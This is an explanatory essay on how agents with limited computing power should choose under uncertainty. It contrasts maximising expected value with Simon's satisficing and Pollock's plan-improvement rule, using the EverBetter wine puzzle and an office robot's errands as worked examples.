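# Satisficing and maximising expected value in agents with limited computing power: adopting positive-value plans and improving them

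## Expected value, plans and agents with limited computing power

Decision theory studies how an agent, human or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected value, which means choosing the option with the highest average value when each possible result is weighted by its probability. The rule grew out of work by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the canonical view of choice under risk is that a perfectly rational person's comparisons of consequences conform to this rule.

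No person or machine has the time or computing power to calculate the expected value of everything it might do. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about what a limited agent should do instead, and two answers matter most here. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed that the agent take the first option that is good enough. John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who also built reasoning programs, proposed that it adopt any plan that improves on the plans it already has, and keep looking for improvements.

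### Expected value and the maximising rule

To work out the expected value of an option, an agent first lists the outcomes to which the option might lead, in such a way that exactly one of them will come about. It then needs two numbers for each outcome: how good the outcome would be, which decision theorists call its utility, and how probable it is if the agent takes the option. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, writes the calculation in this form:

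EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A)

Here A is the option, U(O) is the utility of outcome O, and prob(O/A) is the probability of O given that the agent does A. Σ means adding up the products for all the outcomes.

One of Pollock's examples is a robot vehicle with a package to deliver and a low battery. To use invented figures, suppose a package that arrives on time is worth 10, a late one is worth 2, and a breakdown on the road is worth −20. If the vehicle delivers first, it has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a 0.2 chance of breaking down, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If it recharges first, it will not break down but has a 0.3 chance of being late, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. This is higher, so the vehicle should recharge first.

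The maximising rule is to choose an option that no available alternative exceeds in expected value. Pollock calls such an option optimal, and in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002) he calls the rule the optimality prescription. Options that tie for the highest expected value are all optimal. The test is demanding. An agent may know everything about recharging first and still not know whether it is optimal, because that depends on everything else the vehicle could do.

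Many authors use "expected utility" to mean expected value. Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting* (2006), uses the term differently, for a measure that also allows for the chance that the agent will be unable to perform the action, or even to try. He treats this as a separate correction to decision theory, and his argument against maximising does not depend on it.

### What makes an agent bounded

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) (Martha Pollack, the computer scientist, not John Pollock) note that neither humans nor robots can perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time. A bigger calculation takes longer, and the world can change before it is finished. Simon's term for the subject, "bounded rationality", first appeared in his 1957 collection *Models of Man*, according to an introduction to his work from Competition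 Policy International.

Being bounded is different from being ignorant. An agent that does not know whether it will rain can assign rain a probability and use it to calculate expected value. A bounded agent may have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out what follows from it. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board and nothing is left to chance, yet Simon estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he used a more selective procedure on two such positions, looking only for a line that led to a clearly won game, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

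Simon's wider objection was that, before calculating anything, a maximising agent must assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes without gaps, and attach a probability to each. The rule makes no allowance for unforeseen consequences. He found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do, or could, perform these computations.

A defender of maximising can accept all of this and reply that the rule is a standard of correctness, not a procedure anyone needs to follow. A very long sum has a right answer even if nobody can work it out. On this view, a bounded agent still ought to make the optimal choice, and its limits only excuse it for failing to. The same dispute exists about belief. Nobody can check all their beliefs against one another for consistency, and some philosophers infer that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people. The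 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* leaves open whether they are right.

Pollock asks what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations", and he thinks that a theory of ideal agents does not answer this question. Simon, who was more conciliatory, distinguished how an organism should behave given its limits from how it might do better with greater powers, but he did not think the two viewpoints were opposed. He observed that one usually has to construct a broader criterion that covers two limited procedures in order to say that one is more rational than the other.

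That concession is sensible, and both rival rules still use values and probabilities. A bounded agent needs a test it can carry out. It can judge whether a plan is good enough, or better than its current one, by looking only at options it already has, whereas establishing that no alternative is better would mean considering every option, including those it has never thought of. Even the simpler judgements can be hard when a plan is long and has many uncertain steps, so the agent may have to settle for estimates.

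### Plans and single actions

In classical decision theory, the agent chooses actions one at a time. Pollock objects that actions affect one another. Suppose the delivery vehicle has decided to recharge before delivering, on the assumption that it will use a nearby station, and must now choose a station. The near station costs 3 and a far one costs 1, so the far station is better when that choice is considered alone. But the vehicle has other errands on that side of town that would keep it there all afternoon, and if it goes there first, the chance that the package arrives on time drops from 0.7 to 0.1. The expected value of recharging first, before subtracting the station's price, then falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The same invented figures give these values for the four combinations:

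| | Near station | Far station |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge first | 7.6 − 3 = 4.6 | 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 |
| Deliver first | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Recharging first and using the far station each looked best when considered separately, but a plan that combines them is worth 1.8. The vehicle could have had a plan worth 4.6 by paying more for its electricity.

Pollock uses "plan" to mean a group of actions that the agent considers as a unit. The individual actions are reasonable because they belong to a reasonable plan. Plans have a structure that actions in the classical theory lack. A plan may fix the order of some steps and leave the order of others open, and it may contain conditions, such as taking a detour if the bridge is closed. It may serve one goal or several. Pollock (2000) points out in *Locally Global Planning* that one plan can also contain or overlap with another, so two plans may differ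 in scope as well as in quality. A plan to run two errands can have a higher expected value than a plan to run one of them simply because it does more.

Most plans are local. They cover a small stretch of the future and serve one or a few goals, because an agent's knowledge and goals keep changing. Pollock imagines a planetary rover that learns, partway through its trip, that sand of a certain colour is loose and will bog it down, and that later detects an approaching sandstorm. The discovery about the sand rules out routes that had looked acceptable, and the storm gives the rover a new goal, finding shelter. The rover cannot redo all its planning each time, so it makes a small plan for the new circumstance and tries to fit it in with its other plans.

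The obvious way to keep the maximising rule is to apply it to plans instead of actions, and Pollock reports that researchers in automated planning had generally done this. The method works for the delivery vehicle because there are only four combinations to compare, the best of which is worth 4.6. Pollock objects to extending it to agents, such as the rover, whose possible plans nobody could list in a table.

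### Simon's rule and Pollock's rule

Simon developed his rule, threshold satisficing, while trying to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability. The agent sets a level that counts as good enough, which Simon called an aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. It then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the level. A chess player who sees a forced mate, for example, generally plays it without checking whether another move would also force mate. The level can rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so an agent that sets it too high will eventually find something acceptable. Simon introduced the verb "satisfice" in a second paper, published in 1956, where he contrasted it with "optimize". He was mainly interested in how people and organisations do choose, but he thought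 his definitions might also guide choice in problems far beyond the capacity of any computer.

Pollock wanted a theory of how an agent should choose that a programmer could eventually build into a robot. He introduced his rule, locally global planning, in the workshop paper of 2000 and continued to develop it up to *Thinking about Acting*. The agent keeps a master plan, which merges all the local plans it has adopted and not yet carried out, and changes it whenever the change would raise the master plan's expected value. An agent with no plans compares its first plan with doing nothing. Every adoption is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable for now but can be withdrawn if something better or an unforeseen problem turns up. Pollock compares such a planner to a program that runs as an infinite loop, whereas a maximising planner would be a search that ends when it finds its answer.

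People use the word "satisficing" loosely for both rules, and for almost any method that can stop short of the best option. Computer scientists, for instance, call a search satisficing when any one of many solutions will do, as when a theorem-proving program needs only one valid proof. Pollock adds to the confusion by writing of plans that are "good enough" to act upon, but he distinguishes his rule from Simon's in a footnote to *Against Optimality*. Suppose that an agent starts with no plans, can carry out only one, and would find plans worth 4, 12 and 20, in that order, if it kept looking. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 rejects the plan worth 4, accepts the one worth 12, and stops looking. An agent that follows Pollock's rule adopts the plan worth 4, because it beats doing nothing, then replaces it with the plan worth 12 and later with the plan worth 20, provided it is not too late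 to switch.

The footnote is a little unfair to Simon, since it leaves out that a satisficer's aspiration level can change. A satisficer who easily found a plan worth 12 might well aim higher the next time. Within a single choice, though, the contrast holds, because Simon's agent stops searching once it finds a satisfactory option, while Pollock's remains open to a better plan until it has carried out the one it adopted.

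### No best plan, and no best plan that anyone can find

Pollock argues that an agent should not aim at the best master plan, because there may not be one and because a real agent has no feasible way to find it if there is. These two claims need different evidence.

The options themselves may include no best plan. A finite list of options with expected values always has a highest entry, or several that tie. An infinite list need not have one, just as there is no largest whole number. If every plan has a better alternative, an agent that strictly follows the maximising rule cannot adopt any plan. This holds even for an ideal agent that could survey every plan instantly, so the reply that maximising is a standard for ideal agents fails here too.

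Even when a best plan exists, an agent's limits may make it impossible to find. There may be too many plans to search before the agent has to act, or it may come across the best plan by luck and be unable to recognise it. Pollock argues that an agent reasoning about a complex world in general never reaches a point where its reasoning is complete, so it can never rule out finding a better plan later. Maximising is easier to defend here than when no best plan exists, because the best plan can serve as the standard, and an agent can be said to do well in so far as it comes close. A faster computer or a cleverer search may also bring some problems within reach.

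Pollock changed which objection he emphasised. In the workshop paper of 2000 he first objected that the necessary comparisons were computationally infeasible, then added, as a further logical difficulty, that there might be no optimal plans. In *Against Optimality* the lack of an optimal plan is the main objection, and the impossibility of finding one is secondary. The later argument is more radical but also easier to challenge, because whether a set of plans has a best member depends on which plans count as alternatives, and a critic may count different ones.

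The two claims support each other. A defender of maximising could count only universal plans as options, meaning plans that prescribe what to do in every possible situation for the rest of the agent's existence. Nobody can improve such a plan by adding another errand, and it is at least plausible that one of them is best. But no real agent could construct one for a world of any complexity. To escape both objections, the defender needs a set of options that is closed to further additions and small enough to search. Pollock accepts that such sets exist. A mail-delivery robot with a narrow range of tasks might have one, and he regards optimal plans for such a robot as well defined and worth having.

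## A wine that improves for ever: choosing when no option is best

Pollock's simplest example of a choice with no best option predates his work on plans. In his 1983 article *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?*, he imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, so there is a right time to open it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints a short statement of the puzzle, in which EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever and its owner must decide when to drink it.

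Suppose the owner is immortal, has only one bottle, loses nothing by waiting, and cares only about how good the wine is when she drinks it. She can drink it on any day, or never. The wine is always better the next day, so no day maximises value. Never drinking it doesn't either, because that is worth nothing. Thinking faster would not help her, because the case involves no uncertainty or difficult calculation.

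She might decide each day by comparing a drink today with a drink tomorrow, and wait if tomorrow's would be better. Because the wine always improves, she never opens the bottle. Her mistake is to compare today's wine with tomorrow's when she is not going to drink it tomorrow either. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, find the same mistake in a related puzzle. A man in Purgatory accepts a day in Hell in return for two later days in Heaven. God repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell, and he accepts every time. He spends eternity in Hell because he judged each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

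But foresight does not solve the wine owner's problem. She would drink the wine today if she knew that she would never drink it later, and she would wait if she knew that she would. Suppose that she would drink it on day 50. She must then expect that she would never drink it if she let that day pass. But on day 51 she would expect the same about the days after that, so she would drink it on day 51, and her prediction on day 50 would be wrong. No owner can both predict her own conduct correctly and always choose the better option given that prediction.

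### Wines with and without a ceiling

How much the lack of a best day matters depends on how the wine improves. Suppose first that it is worth 1 − 1/n on day n. It is worth 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100, and its value approaches 1 without reaching it. No day is best, but from day 100 the owner can gain less than 0.01 by waiting any longer. If she does not care about differences smaller than some positive amount ε, however small, she can drink the wine on any day from day 1/ε onwards.

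Now suppose the wine is worth n on day n. Whatever day she picks, some later day is better by a million, or by any other amount. An option is nearly optimal if its value is close to that of the best option, or at least to an upper limit on value. Here there is neither, so "nearly optimal" has no meaning.

The days rank in the same order for both wines, but in decision theory the values assigned to the days also determine which gambles an agent should accept. Suppose the owner can exchange a guaranteed drink on day 100 for a one-in-a-million chance of a drink on some much later day, with nothing otherwise. If the wine's value has a ceiling of 1, the gamble is worth less than 0.000001 however late the day, and she should refuse. If the value rises by 1 a day, a one-in-a-million chance of drinking on day 200 million has an expected value of 200, and she should accept.

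Arntzenius and colleagues make the same distinction with an example in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life rises towards a limit, they think "pick a very large number" is useful, if vague, advice. If utility is proportional to length, they think even this advice requires stipulating an arbitrary threshold. In that case they would rank the choices instead of asking which is rational, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one, and three better than two.

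The standard way to handle infinite cases is to require that a rational agent's utilities have an upper limit. The paper prefers to avoid this requirement. It would exclude the wine that gains 1 a day, but not the wine whose value keeps rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, and there is no best day to drink that wine either.

A maximiser could also try to exploit the lack of a ceiling. Suppose the owner tosses a coin until it lands tails, and drinks the wine on day 2ᵏ if the first tails comes on toss k. This has probability 1/2ᵏ, so each possible k adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. No alternative exceeds it, so the maximising rule counts this plan as optimal. Yet she would certainly do better to drink one day later than planned, whatever the result of the tosses. Waiting the extra day also has infinite expected value, so the maximising rule gives her no reason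 to prefer it.

### Whether any day is a rational choice

One possible conclusion is that the owner faces a dilemma in which every choice is irrational. This follows if it is irrational to take an option while knowing of a better one that is just as easy to get. The philosopher David Schmidtz, quoted in *We Are Optimizers*, supports that premise by arguing that whatever makes us judge an option superior is also a reason to choose it. If the wine's quality is a reason to drink it on day 100, it is a stronger reason to drink it on day 101, and the same is true of any other day and the day after it.

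In *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, Landesman (1995) calls it a "dilemma" when altruists who try to do as much good as possible face an endless series of better options. A trust is a more realistic version of the wine example. If its money grows for as long as the trustees leave it alone, and a larger sum does more good, they can always do more good by waiting another year to spend it.

Pollock rejects the maximising rule because he considers a conclusion of this kind absurd when the rule yields it for plans. A believer in dilemmas may reply that some situations are impossible to handle well. But it is hard to accept the same verdict on an owner who drinks superb wine on day 1,000 and one who never drinks it. The believer can say that the first is less irrational than the second. But then only the ranking distinguishes the two choices, and calling the better one irrational adds only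 that the owner could have done better still, which she knew from the start.

Perhaps, then, requiring the best option is too strict. Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond* discusses how a finite set of options can lack a best one, either because the agent cannot compare some of them or because its preferences run in a circle. For options that cannot be compared, the economist Amartya Sen proposed accepting any option if no other is strictly preferred to it. This standard is weaker than optimality, but no day for drinking the wine meets it, because the next day is always strictly better.

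A still weaker standard would let the owner drink the wine on any day that is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defends a general view of this kind in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, where he denies that rationality requires people to do the best they can for themselves. As Jitendranath points out, Slote goes further than Simon, because he thinks satisficing can be rational even when limited reasoning powers don't make it necessary.

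Slote's critics concentrate on cases in which the best option is available. In *We Are Optimizers*, a house seller has five firm offers, each 20 per cent higher than the one before, and can accept the highest at no extra cost. Taking the fourth seems perverse. According to Metapsychology's review *Satisficing and Maximizing*, several contributors to a collection on the subject, including Schmidtz, hold that settling for less is rational only if it serves a better result overall. These objections apply much less to the wine owner, who has no highest offer to take and no best overall result to aim for. One can therefore reject Slote's general view and still allow her to settle for a good day to drink the wine.

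Philosophers of religion also debate whether an agent may settle for a good enough option when none is best, though none of them attribute the problem to limited computing power. If there is no best possible world, God could have improved on any world he created, and some philosophers use this as an argument for atheism. Kraay (2013) notes in *Can God Satisfice?* that replies to this and related arguments commonly concede that God cannot or need not achieve the best outcome, but insist that he can and must achieve one that is good enough.

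The weak point of the permissive view is its threshold, which Jitendranath thinks can only be set arbitrarily. For the wine with a ceiling, how far its value is from the ceiling gives some guidance, but for the wine that gains 1 unit of value a day, there is no more reason to choose a threshold of 100 than one of 1,000.

Moral philosophy offers a further objection. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several moral theories that require only good enough results, and argues that all of them permit an agent to settle for a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. A similar problem arises for the wine. Suppose a butler has orders to serve it on day 1,000. If every day from day 100 onwards is good enough, the owner may cancel the order and drink the wine on day 100, although she gains nothing by doing so. A defender of satisficing could add that nobody may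 give up a better arrangement for a worse one. But the owner can also improve the arrangement without giving anything up, by telling the butler to serve the wine on day 1,001. It is not obvious why she may decline to make this change if she may not reverse it once she has made it.

### Binding oneself to a date

An owner who accepts the permissive view may still fail to act on it, because on the chosen day she will again prefer to wait. Arntzenius and colleagues examine this problem through a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Most of all she wants to stay, and after that she wants to eat as much apple as possible. She is better off taking each piece than refusing it, whatever she does about the others. If she acts on this reasoning every time, she takes them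 all and has to leave.

If Eve can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. An ordinary resolution would not be enough, because after a million pieces she would have a compelling reason to take another. If she cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. They attribute the harm she then suffers to her inability to bind herself rather than to faulty reasoning.

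The owner of the wine could give the bottle to a butler who will serve it on the appointed day whatever she says in the meantime. This guarantees her a drink but doesn't tell her which day to appoint, since whichever day she chooses, the next would be better. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about Eve, who has no best plan to bind herself to. Binding therefore supplements the permissive view by ensuring that the owner keeps to a good choice, but she still has to pick the date arbitrarily.

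Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault for leading agents to disaster if it does so only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. His objection seems especially pressing for a theory of bounded agents, because if the theory is supposed to advise agents as they are, it must also help those who cannot bind themselves.

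A little weakness of will would help the owner. Suppose she means to wait for ever but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of giving in. She will then drink the wine with probability 1, on day 1,000 on average. If the wine gains one unit of value a day, her expected value is 1,000 units, while an owner with perfect patience gets nothing. Unreliability would harm Eve, however. If she resolved to stop but kept even a tiny, constant and independent chance of taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

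### What changes when the owner can die

Now suppose the owner is mortal, with a 0.99 chance of surviving each day. Her chance of being alive on day n is 0.99ⁿ, so if the wine is worth n on day n, a plan to drink it that day has an expected value of n × 0.99ⁿ. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 multiplies the wine's value by (n + 1)/n and her chance of drinking it by 0.99. The product of these factors is greater than 1 before day 99, so she should wait until then. On day 99 it is exactly 1, so days 99 and 100 tie for best, with an expected value of about 36.6, which falls if she waits any longer.

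The wine with a ceiling now also has a best time, which comes much earlier. Its expected value, (1 − 1/n) × 0.99ⁿ, is highest on days 10 and 11, at about 0.814 on both.

| Day | Ceiling of 1, immortal owner | Ceiling of 1, mortal owner | Gains 1 a day, immortal owner | Gains 1 a day, mortal owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.490 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.814 | 10 | 9.04 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.593 | 50 | 30.25 |
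| 100 | 0.99 | 0.362 | 100 | 36.60 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.133 | 200 | 26.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

If the wine's quality has a ceiling, opening it on day 100 is almost perfect for an immortal owner. For a mortal owner, opening it on day 100 is worth less than half as much as opening it on day 10.

The risk of death does not always produce a best day. If the wine became 2 per cent more valuable each day, waiting a day would multiply its expected value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. The owner would always do better to wait, although she would almost certainly die before she drank it. A ceiling on the wine's value guarantees a best day if her chance of survival falls towards zero. Day 2 of the wine with a ceiling is worth just over 0.49 to the mortal owner, and from day 71 her chance of being alive is lower than that, so no day from then on can beat day 2. That leaves a finite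 number of days, one of which must be at least as good as all the others. A fixed last day also guarantees a best day, however fast the wine improves.

The immortal owner is a problem for Pollock's rule as well as for maximising. An owner who follows his rule might adopt a plan to drink on day 100. On that day she notices that waiting one more day would raise the plan's expected value, so the rule requires her to wait. The same thing happens every day after that, so she never drinks. With the wine that gains 1 a day, a threshold satisficer who settles for a value of 50 will drink on day 50. Pollock's rule works well for the mortal owner of that wine, because she postpones the date until it reaches day 99 and then finds no further improvement.

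The wine example refutes the claim that a rational agent must never choose an option when a better one is available, because sometimes every option has a better alternative. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that agents should choose the best option whenever there is one, which a maximiser can still hold. It also doesn't show that real choices often lack a best option, because real wines eventually spoil and their owners die. Pollock supports that conclusion with a different argument, that an agent can almost always improve a plan by adding something else worth doing.

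## An office robot's errands: why plans that can be extended have no best member

Pollock (2003) develops this argument in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, and uses the same example in *Against Optimality*. An office robot has to copy a document and deliver the copy to one of two offices. Pollock gives no numbers in either work, but suppose that a copy delivered to either office is worth 12. Copying the document and taking it to office 1 subtracts 2 from that value, and doing the same for office 2, which is further away, subtracts 4. Delivery to office 1 is then worth 10, and delivery to office 2 is worth 8.

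The maximising rule seems to favour office 1. But an agent using the rule chooses from a set of alternatives, and the alternatives are less obvious when the agent is choosing plans. For example, the robot may also be considering whether to recharge its battery. It can both recharge and deliver the document, so those two plans aren't alternatives. A theory that applies the rule to plans must therefore specify which plans are alternatives to each other.

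### When two plans compete

In Pollock's terms, two plans compete strongly if carrying out one makes the other impossible. The two deliveries do not compete strongly, since the robot could visit both offices. The robot still should not adopt both plans, because only one office needs a copy.

Pollock therefore defines a second relation. Two plans compete weakly if merging them produces a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of the originals. If the robot visits both offices, the costs add up to 6, but the gain is still only 12. The merged plan is worth 6, which is less than either delivery alone, so the deliveries compete weakly. Recharging does not compete with delivering to office 1. If recharging is worth 5 and the two errands don't interfere, together they are worth 15, and the robot should do both.

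Weak competition, unlike the relation between options in classical decision theory, is not transitive. Pollock's example is a bride who wants something borrowed and something blue, but not two borrowed things or two blue things. Suppose she is considering a borrowed veil, a blue garter and a brooch that is both borrowed and blue. The veil competes with the brooch because both are borrowed, and the brooch competes with the garter because both are blue. But the veil and the garter do not compete, and she may well want both.

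In the classical theory, the agent chooses the best option from a list in which every option excludes the others. The bride can't make such a list by writing down everything that competes with the brooch, because the list would include both the veil and the garter, which don't exclude each other. Suppose the brooch is worth 7, the veil and the garter are worth 4 each, and the veil and garter together are worth 8. Then the brooch is worth more than either of them alone but less than both together.

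Pollock concludes that the maximising rule for plans should be that an agent may adopt a plan if and only if the plan has no weak competitor with a higher expected value. The rule correctly rejects the brooch, but only because it counts the veil and garter together as a competitor. Counting combinations, however, creates a problem for the rule in the case of the office robot.

### Overtaking a plan by adding an errand

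The robot may not deliver to office 2, because delivering to office 1 is better. But it could also deliver to office 2 and then recharge, which is worth 8 + 5 = 13. This beats delivering to office 1, which is worth 10. The two plans still compete, because doing both deliveries and recharging is worth 6 + 5 = 11, which is less than 13. So the robot may not adopt the plan to deliver to office 1 either. Nor may it deliver to office 2 and recharge, because delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15. If restocking the printer is worth another 3, the sequence continues:

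| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Office 2 | 8 |
| Office 1 | 10 |
| Office 2, recharge | 13 |
| Office 1, recharge | 15 |
| Office 2, recharge, restock | 16 |
| Office 1, recharge, restock | 18 |

Each plan competes weakly with the one below it, which is worth more. If there is always another errand worth doing, every plan has a better competitor, so the robot cannot adopt any of them under the rule. It would then do nothing, which is worth 0.

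Pollock thinks that if one plan is better than a competitor, an agent can usually reverse the order by adding an unrelated errand to the competitor. The errand must be worth more than the difference between the two plans, which is 2 for the deliveries, and the extended plan must still compete with the one it overtakes. This second condition can fail. Suppose a second copy has some use, so that delivering to both offices is worth 9. The deliveries still compete, because 9 is less than 10. But making both deliveries and recharging is now worth 14, which is more than either delivering to office 2 and recharging or delivering to office 1 alone. These two plans no longer compete, so the first doesn't rule out the second. Pollock allows for this by saying that the added errand must be well chosen. An agent can also start from a different competitor, such as a longer route to office 1.

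The argument depends on the inferior competitor. The plan to deliver to office 1 and then recharge doesn't compete with the plan only to deliver to office 1. The smaller plan is the beginning of the larger one, so merging them just gives the larger one, worth 15.

The robot is therefore much better off than the immortal wine owner. If she drinks on day 100, she can't have the better wine of day 101, whereas the robot can adopt the plan to deliver to office 1 and add the other errands later. It loses nothing by starting with a plan worth 10, since it can still extend it to one worth 18. The rule counts the value of recharging in favour of office 2 even though the robot could also recharge after going to office 1.

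### Comparing only plans with the same goals

An obvious objection is that the comparison was unfair, because going to office 2 and recharging beats going to office 1 only by doing more. If the robot compares plans with the same goals, office 1 is better, by 10 to 8 for delivery alone and by 15 to 13 for delivery plus recharging.

Pollock considers an objection of this kind, that a merger of two unrelated plans is not a proper object of choice. He answers that agents sometimes need to choose such mergers. For example, if carrying gold and silver together might damage a truck, the truck should carry them on separate trips, and a theory that excluded mergers would miss this better plan.

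The defender doesn't need the ban on mergers that his answer refutes. Taking both metals on one trip and taking them on two trips serve the same two goals, so a rule that compares plans with the same goals can still choose two trips. The office robot's choice is just as simple, because going to office 1 is worth 2 more whichever errands the robot adds to both plans. Pollock accepts that optimisation makes sense if an agent's planning problem is fixed from the start and plans for different goals do not interact. A robot with only the errands in the table meets both conditions.

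Errands that affect one another are a more serious problem for the reply. In the workshop paper of 2000, Pollock rejected comparing local plans by their expected values because those values depend on the agent's other plans. Suppose the charger is beside office 2, so that recharging is worth 9 to a robot that delivers there but still only 5 to one that goes to office 1. Office 1 is the better choice if the robot considers only the delivery (10 against 8), but office 2 is better if it also considers recharging (17 against 15). A third errand near office 1 could reverse the order again. Pollock makes the same point about programs that find the best solution to a small planning problem. If the programmer adds actions and sources of value, the best solution to the larger problem may not contain the best solution to the smaller one.

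The defender must therefore say which goals to include. Including all of the agent's current goals would be less arbitrary than choosing a few, but the goals of an agent such as Pollock's rover change as it travels. Pollock argues that a permanent goal of always avoiding sandstorms could not replace a new goal for each storm. If a storm ever caught the rover in the open, the rover could no longer achieve the permanent goal, but it would still need a reason to avoid the next storm.

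This is a good objection to an all-or-nothing goal, but the designers could instead assign a cost to each storm that catches the rover. They could do the same for anything else that might matter to it, so that new information changed its plans but not its basic values. But then anything the rover might do in the future could be relevant, so only a plan for the rest of its existence would be sure to include everything that affects the choice.

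### Plans for the rest of the robot's existence

A universal plan covers all the robot's time, so no errand can be added to it. Any two universal plans differ in at least one instruction, so they compete strongly. The defender therefore has the list of mutually exclusive options that the wedding example lacked.

Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* credits the term to Schoppers, a researcher in automated planning. Ginsberg reports that Schoppers seemed to think designers could give an agent a completely accurate description of a universal plan for its environment, while several other researchers expected only an approximation.

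The defender can restate the maximising rule so that it doesn't forbid every small plan. An agent may adopt a local plan if and only if some best universal plan includes it. The robot may therefore plan to deliver to office 1 and leave recharging for later, provided a best plan for its whole existence includes the delivery. This holds even though delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth more than delivering to office 1 alone.

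This restatement assumes that one universal plan is best. That doesn't follow from the fact that nothing can be added to a universal plan. The immortal wine owner could write a different universal plan for each day on which she might drink the wine, and each plan would be worse than the plan for the following day.

No real agent could construct a universal plan for a complex world, and in the 2003 paper Pollock argues that a correct theory of rationality cannot require agents to do the impossible. A defender of the restated rule could answer that it requires the robot to deliver to the right office, which the robot can do, even though it cannot work out the whole plan that makes that office the right one.

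The answer is correct, but it makes the rule less useful. Telling the robot to follow the best universal plan is as unhelpful as telling someone who doesn't know a safe's combination to enter the right numbers. They can turn the dial to any number, but they don't know which ones to choose. This objection is about finding the best plan, however, so it would apply even if there certainly were one.

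### Whether a finite robot has a best plan

There is a strong argument that a best plan exists for a real robot. Its sensors can distinguish only a finite number of readings, its memory is finite, and its motors respond to a limited set of commands. If its running time is also limited, it can behave in only finitely many ways.

Suppose a very simple robot gives its motors one of two commands at each step and receives one of two sensor readings between steps. Over three steps, it needs one command for the first step, one for each reading at the second, and one for each of the four possible pairs of readings at the third. That makes seven choices between two commands, or 2⁷ = 128 possible behaviours. Over ten steps the number has 308 digits, but it is still finite. Each behaviour has an expected value, so at least one of them must be best. The robot could not do better by choosing among its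 behaviours at random, because the expected value of a random choice is an average of theirs.

Pollock argues that if an agent in the real world can construct one plan for achieving a goal, it can typically construct infinitely many. He also describes local plans as "indefinitely extendable". There may be no limit to the length of a written plan, but the robot can store only finitely many plans and carry out only a limited part of any one. If each errand takes ten minutes and the robot works continuously for five years, it can do about 263,000 errands. Once its plan includes that many, it can do another only by dropping one, and adding an errand that it will never reach gains nothing. The sequence in the table must therefore end.

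Pollock also argues that an agent's reasoning never ends and may therefore produce better and better master plans without limit. The first claim relies on a result in logic that if an agent's reasoning is rich enough, no mechanical procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from the agent's beliefs.

But a robot can keep reasoning forever without finding endless improvements. A robot with finite memory can represent only finitely many plans, so it must eventually run out of better ones. It may keep searching because it can't tell that it already has the best plan, so Pollock is right that it may never know when to stop. But this doesn't show that there is no best plan.

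The finiteness argument depends on a maximum lifespan. A chance of dying each day is not enough, as we saw with the wine that gained 2 per cent a day. A robot that could go on adding memory and replacing its own parts might have no maximum. The argument also needs some adjustment for agents that can vary their movements continuously. If an agent must act after a signal, and the sooner the better, there is no best moment to act, because it could always have acted slightly sooner. But if the values of its possible plans have a ceiling, it can still choose a nearly optimal one, as could the owner of the wine whose value had a ceiling.

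Given these qualifications, Pollock goes too far when he claims that optimality is not well defined outside toy problems, his term for small planning problems with few relevant actions and conditions. A real robot with fixed hardware and a maximum lifespan has a best possible behaviour, however complicated its environment. For the same reason, there is a best program that its hardware could run, and researchers who study bounded optimality use this program as the standard for a well-designed agent.

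His case against comparing local plans by their separate expected values is much stronger. A robot that can do only three errands in its life still shouldn't reject delivering to office 1 merely because delivering to office 2 and recharging are worth more together. The error arises whenever there is one extra errand that the robot could do in either case, so it doesn't depend on infinity.

For a finite robot, the case against aiming at the best universal plan depends almost entirely on how hard that plan is to find. But the robot may be able to find part of it. If nothing else the robot will ever do depends on which office it visits, any universal plan that sends it only to office 2 would be better if it sent the robot to office 1 instead, so the robot can choose office 1 without working out the rest of the plan. If the charger is beside office 2, the robot must also consider when and where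 it will recharge. The rover has a much harder choice, because its route affects how much power it will have, what it will discover and which dangers it will meet, and each of these affects what it should do next.

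## Three hundred greasy blocks: why a complete plan cannot be computed

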